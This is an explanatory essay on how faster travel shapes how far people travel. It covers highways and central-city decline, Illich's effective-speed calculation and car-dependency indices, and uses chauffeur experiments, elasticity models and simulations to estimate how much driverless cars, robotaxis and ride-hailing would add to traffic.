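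Minneapolis and St Paul, a region that Zahavi studied, have one of the longest records. In *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023*, Levinson (2026) recovered the original 1970 survey and compared it with later ones. On days when they worked, adults travelled for 71 minutes in 1970, 91 in 2019 and 54 in 2023. The morning commute for people driving alone went from 21 minutes to 27 and back to 21. The surveys changed from home interviews to a smartphone app, so small differences mean little, but it is hard to attribute a rise of more than a quarter in daily travel time, followed by a fall of 40 percent, to the change in method. By 2023, more than half of employed adults did at least some work from home on the day of the survey.

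Travel time in the United States peaked in the 1990s, while miles driven kept rising until 2004, according to SSTI's *Travel time peaked in the 1990s, new research shows* (2018). The journal article *Going Nowhere Fast* found that time spent on personal travel fell steadily from 2003 to 2019, probably because Americans were doing more at home. *Going Nowhere Faster* (2024) found that it was even lower in 2023.

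So daily travel time is not fixed at an hour, and it falls when people have less reason to go out. Still, travel time shows no trend with national income, which suggests that over the long run societies have used most of their extra speed to travel farther. Britain appears to have done so. Mike Robinson, a reader commenting on *Autonomous Cars and Induced Demand* at Human Transit, cited National Travel Survey figures showing that people travelled for about an hour a day throughout the survey's forty years. The distance each person travelled rose from 4,500 miles a year in the 1970s to 7,000 in the mid-1990s.

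If travel time is constant, a 10 percent increase in speed leads people to travel 10 percent farther, which is an elasticity of one between distance and speed. The elasticities in the 1978 study were lower, so the same increase in speed would cut total travel time by about 6 percent in Louisville and 2 percent in Boston. People may save some time at first and lose it again over the following decades, as they and their employers move.

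### Highways and the central city

Between 1950 and 1990, the population of large American central cities fell by 17 percent within their 1950 boundaries, while that of their metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, Baum-Snow (2007) estimated how much of this shift was due to highways.

In the theory he tested, a fast road puts more land within a given commuting time of the centre. Land becomes cheaper throughout the area, so households use more of it and the population spreads out. He counted the "rays", or highways running from the central business district to the suburbs, in 139 metropolitan areas. A highway that passes through the centre counts as two rays.

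Cities whose residents were already leaving may have built more highways to serve those residents. Baum-Snow therefore used the 1947 interstate plan as an instrument, as Duranton and Turner later did. A metropolitan area could get several highways in that plan just because it lay between other places. Each planned ray predicted about half an additional ray built.

Each ray reduced the central city's population by about 9 percent, so a highway passing through reduced it by about 18 percent. Baum-Snow calculated that without the interstates the total population of these central cities would have grown by 8 percent. The effect took decades to develop, and was about half as large in his estimates for the years up to 1970.

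*Highway Penetration of Central Cities*, a critique by Cox, Gordon and Redfearn, called the correlation spurious. Baum-Snow (2008), in *Reply to Cox, Gordon, and Redfearn's Comment*, pointed to his robustness checks. The most persuasive one uses data from before the roads existed. If the plan had favoured cities that were already losing residents, it should also be correlated with population changes between 1910 and 1950, and it is not. The data for those years are poor, partly because many cities were annexing land, but the result makes the critics' explanation less likely.

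Even on Baum-Snow's figures, highways explain only about a third of the decline of central cities relative to their metropolitan areas. Other researchers have pointed to crime, school desegregation and white residents leaving as black residents arrived. Jobs also moved out, and central cities' share of metropolitan jobs fell from half in 1950 to less than a third in 1990. Baum-Snow could not tell to what extent firms followed workers out or workers followed firms.

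### How cars weakened their alternatives

A bus passenger who turns up at random waits, on average, for half the gap between buses. Suppose that 600 people an hour use a route and the company runs one bus for every 50 of them. That makes twelve buses an hour and an average wait of two and a half minutes. If half the passengers buy cars and the company halves the service, the rest wait five minutes. Another halving makes the wait ten minutes, and the next makes it twenty. Each cut adds more waiting time than the last and gives the remaining passengers a stronger reason to buy a car too.

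In 1972 the economist Herbert Mohring described the reverse of this process. New passengers justify more buses, which shorten the wait for everyone else. In his model, a company that weighs passengers' waiting time against the cost of running buses sets the frequency in proportion to the square root of ridership. If it lost half its passengers, it would cut the service by 29 percent, which would lengthen the wait by 41 percent. The decline is slower than in the example above, but longer waits still drive away more passengers. Cars also slow the buses down, so each bus makes fewer round trips in a day.

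American public transport carried about 23 billion passengers in 1946 and fewer than 7 billion in 1972, according to the industry association. Over the same period, the number of motor vehicles rose from 34 million to 119 million. Wartime rationing had filled the buses, so the 1946 figure is unusually high. The totals also do not separate passengers who left because they preferred a car from those who left because the service had got worse.

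This mechanism can make a wider road slower, a result known as the Downs-Thomson paradox after Anthony Downs and the British transport economist J. Michael Thomson. Suppose that 10,000 commuters can either drive or take a train on its own track. Driving takes 10 minutes plus 8 minutes for every thousand drivers. The train takes 40 minutes plus 2 minutes for every thousand people who drive, because it runs less often when it has fewer passengers. Commuters switch until the two take equally long, which happens when 5,000 people drive and either trip takes 50 minutes.

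Now the city widens the road, so that each thousand drivers adds only 7 minutes to the drive. Driving takes 45 minutes at first, so train passengers switch to it. The switching stops at 6,000 drivers, when driving and taking the train both take 52 minutes, two minutes longer than before the road was widened.

The paradox depends on the train company cutting its service as passengers leave, and on many commuters being able to choose realistically between car and train. Those conditions roughly held at rush hour in central London, which Thomson knew well, but not in Houston, where few people on the Katy Freeway would otherwise have taken a train.

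Building rules then made the change harder to reverse. From the middle of the twentieth century, most American cities required developers to provide off-street parking. A common rule required shops to have four spaces per 1,000 square feet of floor. A space and its share of the access lane take up roughly 300 square feet, so a single-storey shop needed more land for parking than for the building. The economist Donald Shoup argued in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005) that such rules hide the cost of parking in rents and prices, which people without cars also pay. The rules also push buildings apart, which makes walking between them slower and less pleasant.

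Single-use zoning, which spread across the United States after the Supreme Court upheld it in 1926, keeps shops and offices out of residential districts. It was meant to protect homes from noise and smoke, but it also puts shops beyond walking distance. Even residents who would like to give up driving need a car, and because their neighbours drive too, there are too few passengers for a frequent bus.

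### Illich's calculation

The social critic Ivan Illich made the most famous estimate of how much time a car takes up. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he estimated that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the time spent driving and parking it and the hours worked to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls and taxes. The man travelled 7,500 miles for those hours, an average of less than five miles an hour. Illich remarked that people in countries without a transport industry walk at about the same speed.

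The method is reasonable, but the figure of 1,600 hours looks much too high. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes 300 hours. To reach Illich's total, the driver would have to work most of the other 1,300 hours, close to two-thirds of a full-time year, to pay for the car. Zahavi estimated in the same period that households with cars spent 10 to 11 percent of their income on travel, as Mokhtarian and Chen report. At that share, the driver would work about 220 hours to pay for his travel, for a total of 520 hours and an effective speed of 14 miles an hour. If the car took twice that share of his pay, his effective speed would still be 10 miles an hour.

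Fourteen miles an hour is about three times Illich's figure and much faster than walking. But it is roughly the speed of a fit cyclist, and Illich thought the bicycle was the better machine.

The calculation can also be written as a formula. If $v$ is the speed of the car, $c$ is its cost per mile and $w$ is the driver's take-home pay per hour, then

$$\text{effective speed} = \frac{1}{1/v + c/w}.$$

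If a car averages 25 miles an hour and costs 50 cents a mile, someone who takes home $10 an hour has an effective speed of 11 miles an hour, and someone who takes home $60 has one of 21. Doubling the car's speed at the same cost per mile raises the low earner's effective speed only to 14 and the high earner's to 35. This supports the "equity" half of Illich's title better than his own number does. Faster travel is worth most to people who earn the most per hour, but if the city spreads out in response, everyone has to travel farther.

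Effective speed leaves out much of what people buy a car for, such as carrying children and shopping, staying dry, and leaving when they like. It is also an average, so it doesn't show what one more trip costs. Once a household has paid for the car and its insurance, an extra mile costs little more than the fuel, so the owner may sensibly drive a trip that would look wasteful by Illich's accounting.

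Illich's other idea, "radical monopoly", has lasted better. This is when one kind of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need that people used to meet for themselves. Cars have a radical monopoly where the shops are five miles away along a road with no pavement. People there who would rather walk are locked in to driving, even if fifty companies make cars and none has a monopoly in the ordinary sense.

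### Measuring car dependency

In *Car Dependency in Urban Accessibility*, Campanelli, Marzolla and colleagues (2026) measured how much 18 European and North American cities depend on cars. For each neighbourhood, they counted the shops, services and leisure places that residents can reach by car and by public transport, giving less weight to those that take longer to reach. Their index is the car score minus the public transport score, divided by the sum of the two. It is zero when car and public transport are equally good and positive when the car is better.

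Only the city of Paris (-0.11) and Zurich (-0.02) scored below zero. New York scored 0.24, Chicago 0.27 and Rome 0.34. A score of a third means a resident's car score is twice the public transport score. In cities with higher scores, more people drove to work. Within Vienna, richer districts had more cars, and among districts with similar incomes, the more car-dependent ones had more cars. This may be partly because people who like driving choose to live away from the metro.

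The absolute scores depend on an arbitrary allowance of 15 minutes per car trip for parking and walking, and on where the city boundary falls. Including the inner suburbs raises Paris's score from -0.11 to 0.17. Seattle also scores slightly better than Berlin, which is another reason for caution about the ranking. The differences between neighbourhoods are more reliable and tend to follow the rail lines.

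Campanelli and colleagues also simulated Rome's planned metro extensions and estimated that they would take about 60,000 commuting vehicles off the roads. But Rome has spread out around the car for seventy years, so the extensions would lower the city's average index by only 0.03, and by 0.06 for people within five minutes' walk of a new station.

### What people gained

The same index can be read as a measure of what cars provide. In 16 of the 18 cities, a resident with a car can reach more than a resident without one. Marchetti calculated that a driver who goes eight times as fast as a walker can cover about 64 times the area in the same hour, and choose among the jobs, homes and friends within it. The suburbs offered more space to people who left the central cities Baum-Snow studied, and in his theory the new roads also lowered land prices for those who stayed.

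Much of this travel is for pleasure. Commuting made up less than a fifth of American household trips in 2022, while social and recreational trips made up almost a third, according to FHWA's *Vehicles and Travel Demand* (2025). The benefits are uneven, though. Nearly 30 percent of households with incomes under $25,000 had no vehicle, compared with fewer than 4 percent of those above $100,000. For a poor household in a car-dependent city, getting a car may be the quickest route to a better job. Going without one is a greater disadvantage than it would have been in 1920, when the shops were closer and the trams still ran.

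### Has driving reached a limit?

Driving stopped growing in many rich countries around the turn of the century, though it should have kept growing if every improvement in travel simply produced more of it. Adam Millard-Ball and Lee Schipper found in *Are We Reaching Peak Travel?* (2011) that travel had levelled off in eight industrialised countries. In the United States, vehicle miles per person were 9,963 in 2003 and 9,937 in 2019, according to a policy brief by Speroni, Taylor and Garrett (2023), also called *Going Nowhere Fast*. Suggested causes include fuel prices, an ageing population, stricter licensing for young drivers, a preference for city living, and the fact that nearly everyone who wanted a car already had one.

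The number of registered vehicles per 100 people in the United States rose from about 82 in 2008 to 88 in 2024. Streetsblog USA's *Has America Already Hit Peak Car* (2013) had reported a forecast by Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan that the number of cars per person would probably keep falling.

The evidence since the pandemic is contradictory. Chen and González (2026), in *Hybrid Work and the Restructuring of Urban Mobility in U.S. Cities*, found that daily car travel in 15 metropolitan areas rose by about 5 kilometres per person between 2019 and 2024, even though many more people worked from home. Trips became shorter but more frequent. The increase amounts to almost 1,200 miles a year, yet FHWA's totals imply that driving per person fell by about 2 percent nationwide. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless people elsewhere cut their driving sharply. Chen and González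 used a commercial model that simulates trips from phone and vehicle data, whereas FHWA's totals also include trucks and vans. Including those vehicles makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because *The Changing Composition of U.S. Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026) found that commercial driving has grown over the past two decades while household driving has declined.

Household driving in the United States seems to have roughly levelled off, though total traffic is still growing, by 0.8 percent in the first half of 2026 (FHWA, 2026). Part of the reason for the plateau is that driving takes up the driver's time. Americans now have 298 million vehicles but only about 240 million driving licences, and each driver can use only one vehicle at a time.

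## How much more would people travel if they no longer had to drive?

Household driving is limited by the time it takes from the driver and by the need for a driver in every car. Driverless cars would remove both limits. To estimate how much more people would then travel, researchers have hired chauffeurs for volunteers, studied how people with ordinary cars respond to cost, and simulated whole regions. Their estimates range from an increase of a few percent to a near doubling, partly because the studies count different kinds of extra travel.

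### Where the extra miles come from

A driverless car that a household owns can add to vehicle miles travelled (VMT) in four ways:

- Time in the car costs the traveller less. Someone who can work or sleep on the way will put up with a longer commute, or visit friends farther away.
- People who can't drive can travel by car on their own. They include children, many old people and people with some disabilities. Taiebat and colleagues cite a 2016 study that put the most these groups could add at 14 percent of American VMT.
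- Trips move to the car from buses, trains, bicycles and walking.
- The car travels empty, to avoid a parking fee, collect somebody or fetch a parcel.

One change of habit can involve several of these. A bus passenger who lives ten miles from work adds 20 miles of car traffic a day if she switches to her own driverless car, and 40 if she sends it home while she works. She might also move farther out, but that takes years, so no short experiment would detect it.

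### The Bay Area pilot

Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, pointed out that surveys on this subject ask people to imagine using a driverless car, which they have never had. In 2017 they gave each of 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area the nearest available substitute, a chauffeur for 60 hours over seven days. The chauffeur drove the family's own car, and the family could send him on errands alone or lend him and the car to friends. A phone app and a device in the car recorded the household's travel during that week, the week before and the week after.

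Participants' vehicles traveled a total of 6,118 miles in the chauffeur week, 83 percent more than the average of 3,344 in the other two weeks. Miles with only the chauffeur in the car accounted for 21 percent of the increase, and trips carrying friends or relatives without the main participant for another 13 percent. Trips after six in the evening rose by 88 percent and trips longer than 20 miles by 91 percent. Responses varied widely. One participant's mileage fell slightly, while a retiree's rose from 117 miles a week to 516.

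Another retiree warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she rarely left her neighbourhood, but she then more than tripled her car travel. She first attributed this to novelty ("I had a chauffeur so I wanted to use it!"), then added that she had wanted for a long time to make some of the longer trips but hadn't felt like driving. Both explanations are believable, and a one-week trial can't distinguish between them.

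The pilot's thirteen participants are far too few for a general estimate, and some were recruited through a Berkeley Facebook group and a wealthy retirement community. The pilot also tracked only one car in each household, so if the chauffeur took over a trip that a spouse would have made in a second car, that trip counted as extra driving.

### The Sacramento experiment

*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) tracked every car in each household. This larger study ran in the Sacramento region from August 2019 until the pandemic stopped it in March 2020. Of the 43 households, 34 had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, again for 60 hours a week. The researchers compared those weeks with the week before, the week after and a week from a 2018 regional travel survey.

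Households' vehicle miles traveled rose by 60 percent. The chauffeured car covered 114 percent more miles, but the households' other cars covered 53 percent fewer, because the chauffeur could take one person to work and come back for another. The pilot probably overstated the increase because it had no record of the other cars.

Without the empty trips, VMT rose by 33 percent. Empty trips made up 47.5 percent of the added miles. The study's summary gives a figure of over half, but that includes trips on which the chauffeur carried friends, relatives or children with no adult from the household. Nearly four-fifths of the empty miles came from returning home or going to pick somebody up, while errands and shopping accounted for 17 percent. A driverless car's empty mileage may therefore depend much more on where it parks than on whether it can run errands.

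The participants themselves hardly went out more often. The number of trips with a passenger rose by 3 percent, which could easily be chance, but their average length rose by 17 percent. Social and recreational trips rose by 5 percent in number and 46 percent in length. Over the long run, people have likewise mostly used faster travel to go farther.

Public transport trips fell by 71 percent, ride-hailing by 58 percent and cycling by 37 percent. Walking fell by 13 percent, though the change in its share of trips may be due to chance. Only nine of the households had used public transport, and it had made up 2 percent of trips, so the 71 percent fall is based on a handful of people. Several of them had been commuting to downtown Sacramento, where parking is scarce and expensive, and now had the chauffeur drop them off and take the car home. Leaving out empty trips, total miles by all modes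 rose by 21 percent and car miles by 33 percent, which implies that about a quarter of the extra car travel with passengers replaced travel by other modes.

### Who drove more

| Households | Change in VMT | Without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| All | +60% | +33% |
| Retired people | +121% | +101% |
| People living alone | +113% | +58% |
| Families with children | +18% | -10% |
| Under 127 miles a week in 2018 | +137% | +110% |
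| 127 to 243 miles | +93% | +52% |
| Over 243 miles | +27% | +5% |

Households that had driven least increased their driving most, but part of this contrast may be an artefact of how the households were grouped. Harb and colleagues sorted them by their mileage in a single week of 2018 and also used that week for comparison. Some households in the lowest group had probably just driven less than usual that week, so a return to their normal mileage would have looked like an increase.

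Still, the difference is large, and it matters for traffic because heavy drivers account for most of the miles. The average household in Taiebat and colleagues' national survey data drove 16,254 miles a year, or about 313 a week, which would put it in the top group. For that group, nearly all of the increase came from empty trips. People who already spend much of the day on the road have little time to travel more, even if somebody else is driving.

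The study's largest increase in vehicle miles travelled, 700 percent, was in a household made up of an elderly person and someone whose disability prevented them from driving. The disabled member had relied on public transport for about 200 miles of travel a week. With the chauffeur, their one-hour commute took half as long, and they travelled 156 miles a week for social activities instead of 74. Excluding this household lowers the overall increase only from 60 percent to 56.

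The experiment provides much less evidence about children. Only one of the 11 families with children ever had the chauffeur drive a child alone. In the pilot, by contrast, children travelling without a parent accounted for 69 percent of one family's increase. The effect on the school run depends on whether parents would trust a driverless car more or less than a stranger.

### Novelty, cost and missing traffic

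A household that has a chauffeur for only one week has an obvious reason to move trips into that week, and a third of the Sacramento participants said they had moved some activities. To check whether this had reduced travel in the weeks before and after, Harb and colleagues compared those weeks with each other and with the 2018 survey week, and found no significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because travel varies so much from week to week that a sample of 43 households could be too small to detect a sizeable shift.

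The households with a chauffeur for two weeks offer a better test. Six of the nine drove 6 to 55 percent less in the second week, two drove more and one hardly changed. The researchers attribute most of the difference to single events such as a trip to San Francisco, but a special outing in the first week is what novelty would produce. Excluding all trips that began or ended outside the region reduces the overall increase to 44 percent. This is probably a fairer figure for ordinary life, though it also leaves out some trips that owners of driverless cars would make.

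Other features of the experiment held travel down. Just over half the participants said the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and 70 percent thought they would have used a real driverless car more. One cancelled a late trip because she wanted the chauffeur early the next morning. Participants had to book their hours in advance, which ruled out many spontaneous trips. The study also excluded households without a car, some of which would presumably have travelled much more.

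The free service is less of a problem than it sounds because, although the university paid the chauffeur, households paid for their own fuel, tolls and parking. An extra mile therefore cost them about as much as it would cost someone who had already bought a driverless car. The experiment did not test whether people would buy one. Two-thirds of the participants said they couldn't wait for driverless cars, and 88 percent had a university degree, compared with 29 percent of people in the region, so they may resemble the first buyers but are a poor guide to how many people will buy.

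The most serious omission is traffic. The Sacramento region has about 2.5 million people, so 43 households could drive as much as they liked without slowing anyone down. If everyone wanted to drive 60 percent more, they would slow each other down. The standard engineering formula for travel time gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a road starts exactly at capacity, its capacity stays the same, and people drive 0.4 percent less for each 1 percent increase in travel time. Traffic then rises by about 41 percent instead of 60, and each trip takes 38 percent longer. On a badly overloaded road, where travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, traffic rises by only 20 percent but trips take twice as long.

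Even this may overstate how much congestion would discourage travel, because an empty car has no passenger to lose patience. If its owner doesn't need it until five o'clock, a traffic jam on its way home only means she pays for a little more energy.

### A household model of time and money

Taiebat and colleagues based their elasticities of driving (about 0.1 for fuel cost and 0.4 for time cost) on survey data and a model in which a household divides both its money and its time between driving and everything else. Let $M$ be the miles it drives and $y$ its other consumption, priced at one dollar a unit. Fuel costs $p$ per mile, a mile takes $t$ hours, a unit of other consumption takes $s$ hours, and the household earns $w$ per hour. Out of $H$ available hours, it works whatever is left after driving and consuming. Its spending must equal its earnings, so

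$$pM + y = w(H - tM - sy), \quad\text{or}\quad (p + wt)M + (1 + ws)y = wH.$$

The full price of a mile is therefore $p + wt$, the fuel cost plus the pay the household could have earned in that time. Based on the survey's averages, fuel costs about 10 cents a mile and time about 58 cents, and a driverless car reduces the time cost.

Taiebat and colleagues valued time spent on work-related trips at the full hourly wage implied by a household's income, and time spent on other trips at half that wage. They then compared 114,923 households to see how much more people drove if each mile cost them less, allowing for income, household size, number of cars and location.

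The elasticity of driving with respect to the full price was 0.39. The researchers' model predicts a much lower elasticity for fuel alone than for time, because fuel is only about 15 percent of the full price. A 1 percent change in the cost of fuel therefore changes the price of a mile by only 0.15 percent, and an overall elasticity of 0.39 would give about 0.06 for fuel and 0.33 for time. The researchers found a gap of about this size, so it can be explained without their suggestion that people may respond differently to a dollar of fuel and a dollar's worth of time.

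A bigger worry is that the estimate for time may be too high. The researchers calculated time cost per mile by dividing by miles driven, which is also the quantity they wanted to explain. If a household's mileage is recorded as too high, its time cost per mile looks too low, and a lower time cost then seems to cause more driving. People who live far from work also tend to use fast roads, so their miles take less time because they drive a lot, not the other way round. The estimate also depends on how time is valued, and pricing every trip at the full wage lowers the elasticity for time to 0.23.

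For the forecast, Taiebat and colleagues combined the elasticities with a range of possible improvements. If fuel economy rises by a fraction $X$ and time cost falls by a fraction $Y$, miles driven change by a factor of roughly $(1+X)^{0.1}(1-Y)^{-0.4}$. With a 20 percent improvement in fuel economy, this gives:

| Fall in time cost | Increase in miles driven |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 20% | 11% |
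| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 47% |

Their published range is 2 to 47 percent, and almost all of it reflects uncertainty about how much less people will mind time in a car. One survey they cite found that a car fitted out as an office would reduce the cost people assign to travel time by 26 percent, which implies about 15 percent more driving. Comparisons between train passengers and drivers suggest a reduction of 25 to 60 percent. The upper end seems optimistic for daily travel, because many trips are too short for real work or sleep, and some people feel sick when they read in a car.

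The forecast covers only people who already drive and leaves out empty trips and congestion, so it is best compared with the 33 percent increase in Sacramento that excludes empty trips. With an elasticity of 0.4, travel would have risen that much if the chauffeur had cut the cost of time by about half. The 5 percent increase among the households that already drove most implies a cut of only about 11 percent.

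The two studies differ on which income groups respond most. In the model, rich households do, with an elasticity for time of 0.47 in the top income group and 0.29 in the bottom one. In Sacramento, VMT rose by 63 percent in households with incomes under $75,000 and by 36 percent in those above $150,000. But each income group had only 10 to 16 households, and most of the richer ones were families whose schedules left little room for more travel. The model's survey data are therefore better evidence on this point, although the model calculates the value of time from income.

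### Higher estimates from a later survey

*Driving the Future* (Shatnawi, Gonzalez and Mikayilov, 2025), a paper from the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC, repeated the exercise with the American household survey of 2022. It estimated elasticities of 0.57 for time and 0.34 for fuel. Responses were stronger in rural areas, where people travel farther and have few alternatives to the car. The elasticity for time ranged from 0.51 to 1.84 across income groups, and the richest households again responded most.

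If automation lowers the time cost of driving by 45 percent, the top of the range that Shatnawi and colleagues consider, driving would rise by 27 percent with an elasticity of 0.40, rise by about 40 percent with one of 0.57, and triple with one of 1.84. A household in the top income group of the 2017 survey drove for about 600 hours a year, so tripling that would mean its members spent a combined total of around five hours a day in the car. People could hardly keep this up, even in comfort, so the elasticity of 1.84 can't hold over such a large change in cost.

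The overall estimate of 0.57 is also near the bottom of the range for the income groups, which suggests that the highest figure is unusual. The 2022 survey covered only about 8,000 households, against almost 130,000 in 2017, and estimates from small groups are erratic. The later paper gives good reason to think that the response could be stronger than 0.4, but it is weak evidence that the response is several times stronger among the rich.

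### Why the pooled average is only 6 percent

In 2026 Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined the results of 26 earlier studies. The average increase in vehicle miles traveled was 5.95 percent (Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*). The increase was 5.3 percent for shared driverless cars and 6.9 percent for those that were not shared.

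According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026), Mattingly said that even an increase of this size would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming important junctions. Whether he is right depends on the road. Where travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, 6 percent more traffic makes a trip 26 percent longer. On a road just at capacity, the same increase makes a trip about 3 percent longer under the standard formula.

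The pooled average is only a tenth of the Sacramento figure, mainly because the two numbers measure different things. Every household in the Sacramento study had a driverless car or a close substitute, while simulations often cover a whole region in which only some people have one. If a tenth of a region's driving came from households that behaved like Sacramento's, its total VMT would rise by 6 percent. One forecast by the consultancy Fehr & Peers, which Harb and colleagues describe, put the increase at 5 to 20 percent if half of cars were driverless and 35 percent if all were.

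Many simulations also leave out some kinds of extra travel. An early model of a shared fleet assumed that people would make the same trips as before, so its 10 percent increase in driving came entirely from empty cars travelling between passengers. Other simulations include changes that reduce driving. In a model of the Seattle area, driving changed by anywhere from a 30 percent fall to a 20 percent rise, depending on the assumptions about the value of time, road capacity and parking costs. An average of such results does not predict the outcome under any particular set of conditions.

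The estimate also depends on which studies are reviewed. A team at the Technical University of Vienna reviewed a few dozen modelling studies and estimated that VMT would rise by 15 to 59 percent if many people owned driverless cars, according to Mobility Lab, a transport website. Two reviews of similar studies should not differ this much if those studies give a clear answer. For a household that owns a driverless car when most others do not, an increase of 20 to 50 percent seems a better guess than 6 percent. The increase across a whole region would be smaller until most people had a driverless car, and congestion would then limit it.

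In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) makes a more basic objection to the pooled result. He classified the studies behind it and found that most were simulations or relied on old travel surveys. They assume that driverless cars will make travel cheaper and less tiring, then report that people travel more. Few use data on real passengers, prices or occupancy. Riggs argues that this systematically inflates the forecasts.

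He is right about the circularity. Suppose that automation lowers the full cost of a mile by 30 percent. With an elasticity of 0.39, driving increases by 15 percent. Earlier forecasts used elasticities between 1.0 and 2.3, which would give increases of 43 to 127 percent for the same reduction in cost. The computer model adds detail about where and when people drive, but the modeller's assumptions largely determine the total.

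The forecasts are not necessarily too high. Modellers can also bias a forecast downward by holding the number of trips fixed or assuming that strangers will share rides. The chauffeur experiments, which recorded what people did, found larger increases in travel than most simulations. Riggs reports that the empty share of Waymo's robotaxi mileage fell from about 63 percent to 44 percent after 2023, which shows that a company can learn to run its fleet with less waste. A household's car is different because it usually has no other passenger to collect after dropping its owner at work.

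### Drivers of partly automated cars

Some evidence on real behaviour comes from people whose cars steer and brake for themselves on some roads but still need the driver's attention. Scott Hardman of the University of California, Davis, interviewed 35 owners of Teslas with Autopilot, and 19 said they travelled more because of it. They found driving less tiring, and about a third of the group had replaced some flights with long drives. A European survey asked 359 people who had tried a more advanced system what they would do if they owned one. A quarter expected to make more trips and 39 percent expected longer ones.

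These drivers could not sleep or work at the wheel, so comfort alone seems to have some effect, particularly on long journeys. Its size is much less certain. The Europeans were predicting their own behaviour, and people who already planned to drive long distances had more reason to buy a car with Autopilot. Teslas are also cheap to run, which would have encouraged longer trips even without Autopilot.

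## Do robotaxi fleets add traffic or remove it?

Robotaxis are driverless cars that companies run as taxis. So far the evidence suggests that they add traffic, mainly because they drive empty for over two-fifths of their mileage and carry few people at a time. But a robotaxi can pick up someone else after dropping a passenger at work, while a household's driverless car has to park or drive home. A fairly small fleet might therefore replace a city's private cars, and traffic would fall if passengers going the same way shared rides.

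### The Lisbon simulation

*Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, presents the most detailed version of this hope. It simulates a weekday in Lisbon on which shared driverless cars replace the city's private cars and buses. The simulation uses about 1.2 million daily trips from a travel survey, keeping the origin, destination and time of each one. People walk or cycle if the trip is under a kilometre, take the metro if it runs close to both ends with no more than one change, and use shared cars for all other trips.

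The researchers compared an unpooled fleet, in which each car carried one passenger at a time, with a pooled fleet, in which up to eight strangers rode together. In the pooled fleet, a central dispatcher could make each passenger wait up to five minutes and could lengthen the ride by up to a fifth.

| Scenario | Cars needed, as a share of the old number | Car kilometres, all day | Car kilometres, morning peak |
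|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with metro | 10% | +6% | +9% |
| Pooled, no metro | 13% | +22% | +25% |
| Unpooled, with metro | 17% | +44% | +55% |
| Unpooled, no metro | 23% | +89% | +103% |
| Pooled, with metro, half of car trips still in private cars | 78% | +30% | +36% |
| Unpooled, with metro, half of car trips still in private cars | 82% | +51% | +56% |

With pooling and a metro, Lisbon could do without nine in ten of its cars, but the remaining tenth would together drive slightly farther than all the old ones had. Each would cover about 190 kilometres a day, ten times as far as the average private car had driven within the city. Fully shared fleets would free every on-street parking space in Lisbon, or almost a fifth of the street area. Having fewer cars does much less to reduce congestion, which depends on how many are moving.

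The extra distance came from empty cars moving to their next passenger, from detours, and from people who used to take the bus. The 6 percent figure slightly overstates the traffic added by the pooled fleet, because the baseline leaves out the buses it replaced. The Forum put buses at 13 percent of Lisbon's vehicle kilometres. If those buses are counted, total traffic would have fallen by about 7 percent with pooling and a metro, but risen in every other scenario. The results for mixed fleets are probably too pessimistic, since the researchers also removed the buses in those scenarios and put half of the displaced passengers into private cars.

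Two assumptions matter more than these details. The first is that nobody travels more. The number of trips stayed the same even though average waiting time in the pooled fleet was 86 percent shorter than for public transport and trips were 13 percent quicker. This assumption rules out induced demand, and the Forum acknowledged that extra travel might erode some of the benefits. The second is that everyone takes part. Former drivers would have spent 8 percent longer travelling in the pooled fleet than in their own cars, and in a real city they could refuse to switch.

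Other simulations find that pooling can cut driving substantially. The Forum cites an analysis of a year of New York taxi trips, which found that sharing could have cut the distance driven by 40 percent. In a simulation of Minneapolis and St Paul by Gurumurthy (2020), robotaxis generated 13 percent more VMT, while pooling cut the fleet's mileage by 17 percent and its empty mileage by 26 percent. These are estimates of what pooling could achieve if passengers accepted it.

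### Uber and Lyft in San Francisco

Uber and Lyft also promised to reduce congestion, and they have operated long enough for researchers to check. In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) compared San Francisco in 2010, when hardly anyone used such services, with the city in 2016.

For six weeks in late 2016, the researchers collected the positions of available cars from the two companies' systems every five seconds. They inferred that a car had picked up a passenger when it disappeared from the data, and had dropped the passenger off when it reappeared. They also had speed measurements for about 1,450 stretches of road in both years. They used the city's travel model, which did not include ride-hailing, to estimate how much traffic would have grown anyway because of new residents, new jobs and changes to the roads.

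The roads slowed much more than the model predicted they would have without ride-hailing, especially where and when ride-hailing was most common. Erhardt and colleagues estimated that weekday delay rose by 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, and that it would have risen by 22 percent without Uber and Lyft.

Their figures imply that ride-hailing added only about 5 percent to the city's VMT but a third to its delay. Many of the streets were already crowded, so each additional car slowed the others considerably. Stopping also caused delay, because each pickup or drop-off disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds on major streets and 80 seconds on smaller ones. Robotaxis have to stop for passengers too, so eliminating empty miles would not eliminate this delay.

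The result depends on the travel model's prediction for a city without ride-hailing. Uber's representatives argued that deliveries or tourism might explain the extra congestion. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that tourism could have added at most 1 percent to trips within the city, but they had no data on delivery vans. Deliveries could explain the result only if they had grown on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing, which seems unlikely because the effect was particularly large in the evening.

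Ride-hailing added so much traffic because each ride-hailing car on a street took, on average, only about 0.3 of another car off it. In the surveys that Erhardt and colleagues reviewed, 43 to 61 percent of ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. Car ownership in San Francisco did not fall either, averaging 1.08 cars per household in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016. In other cities, passengers chose a pooled ride for only 13 to 20 percent of trips, and some of those rides picked up nobody else.

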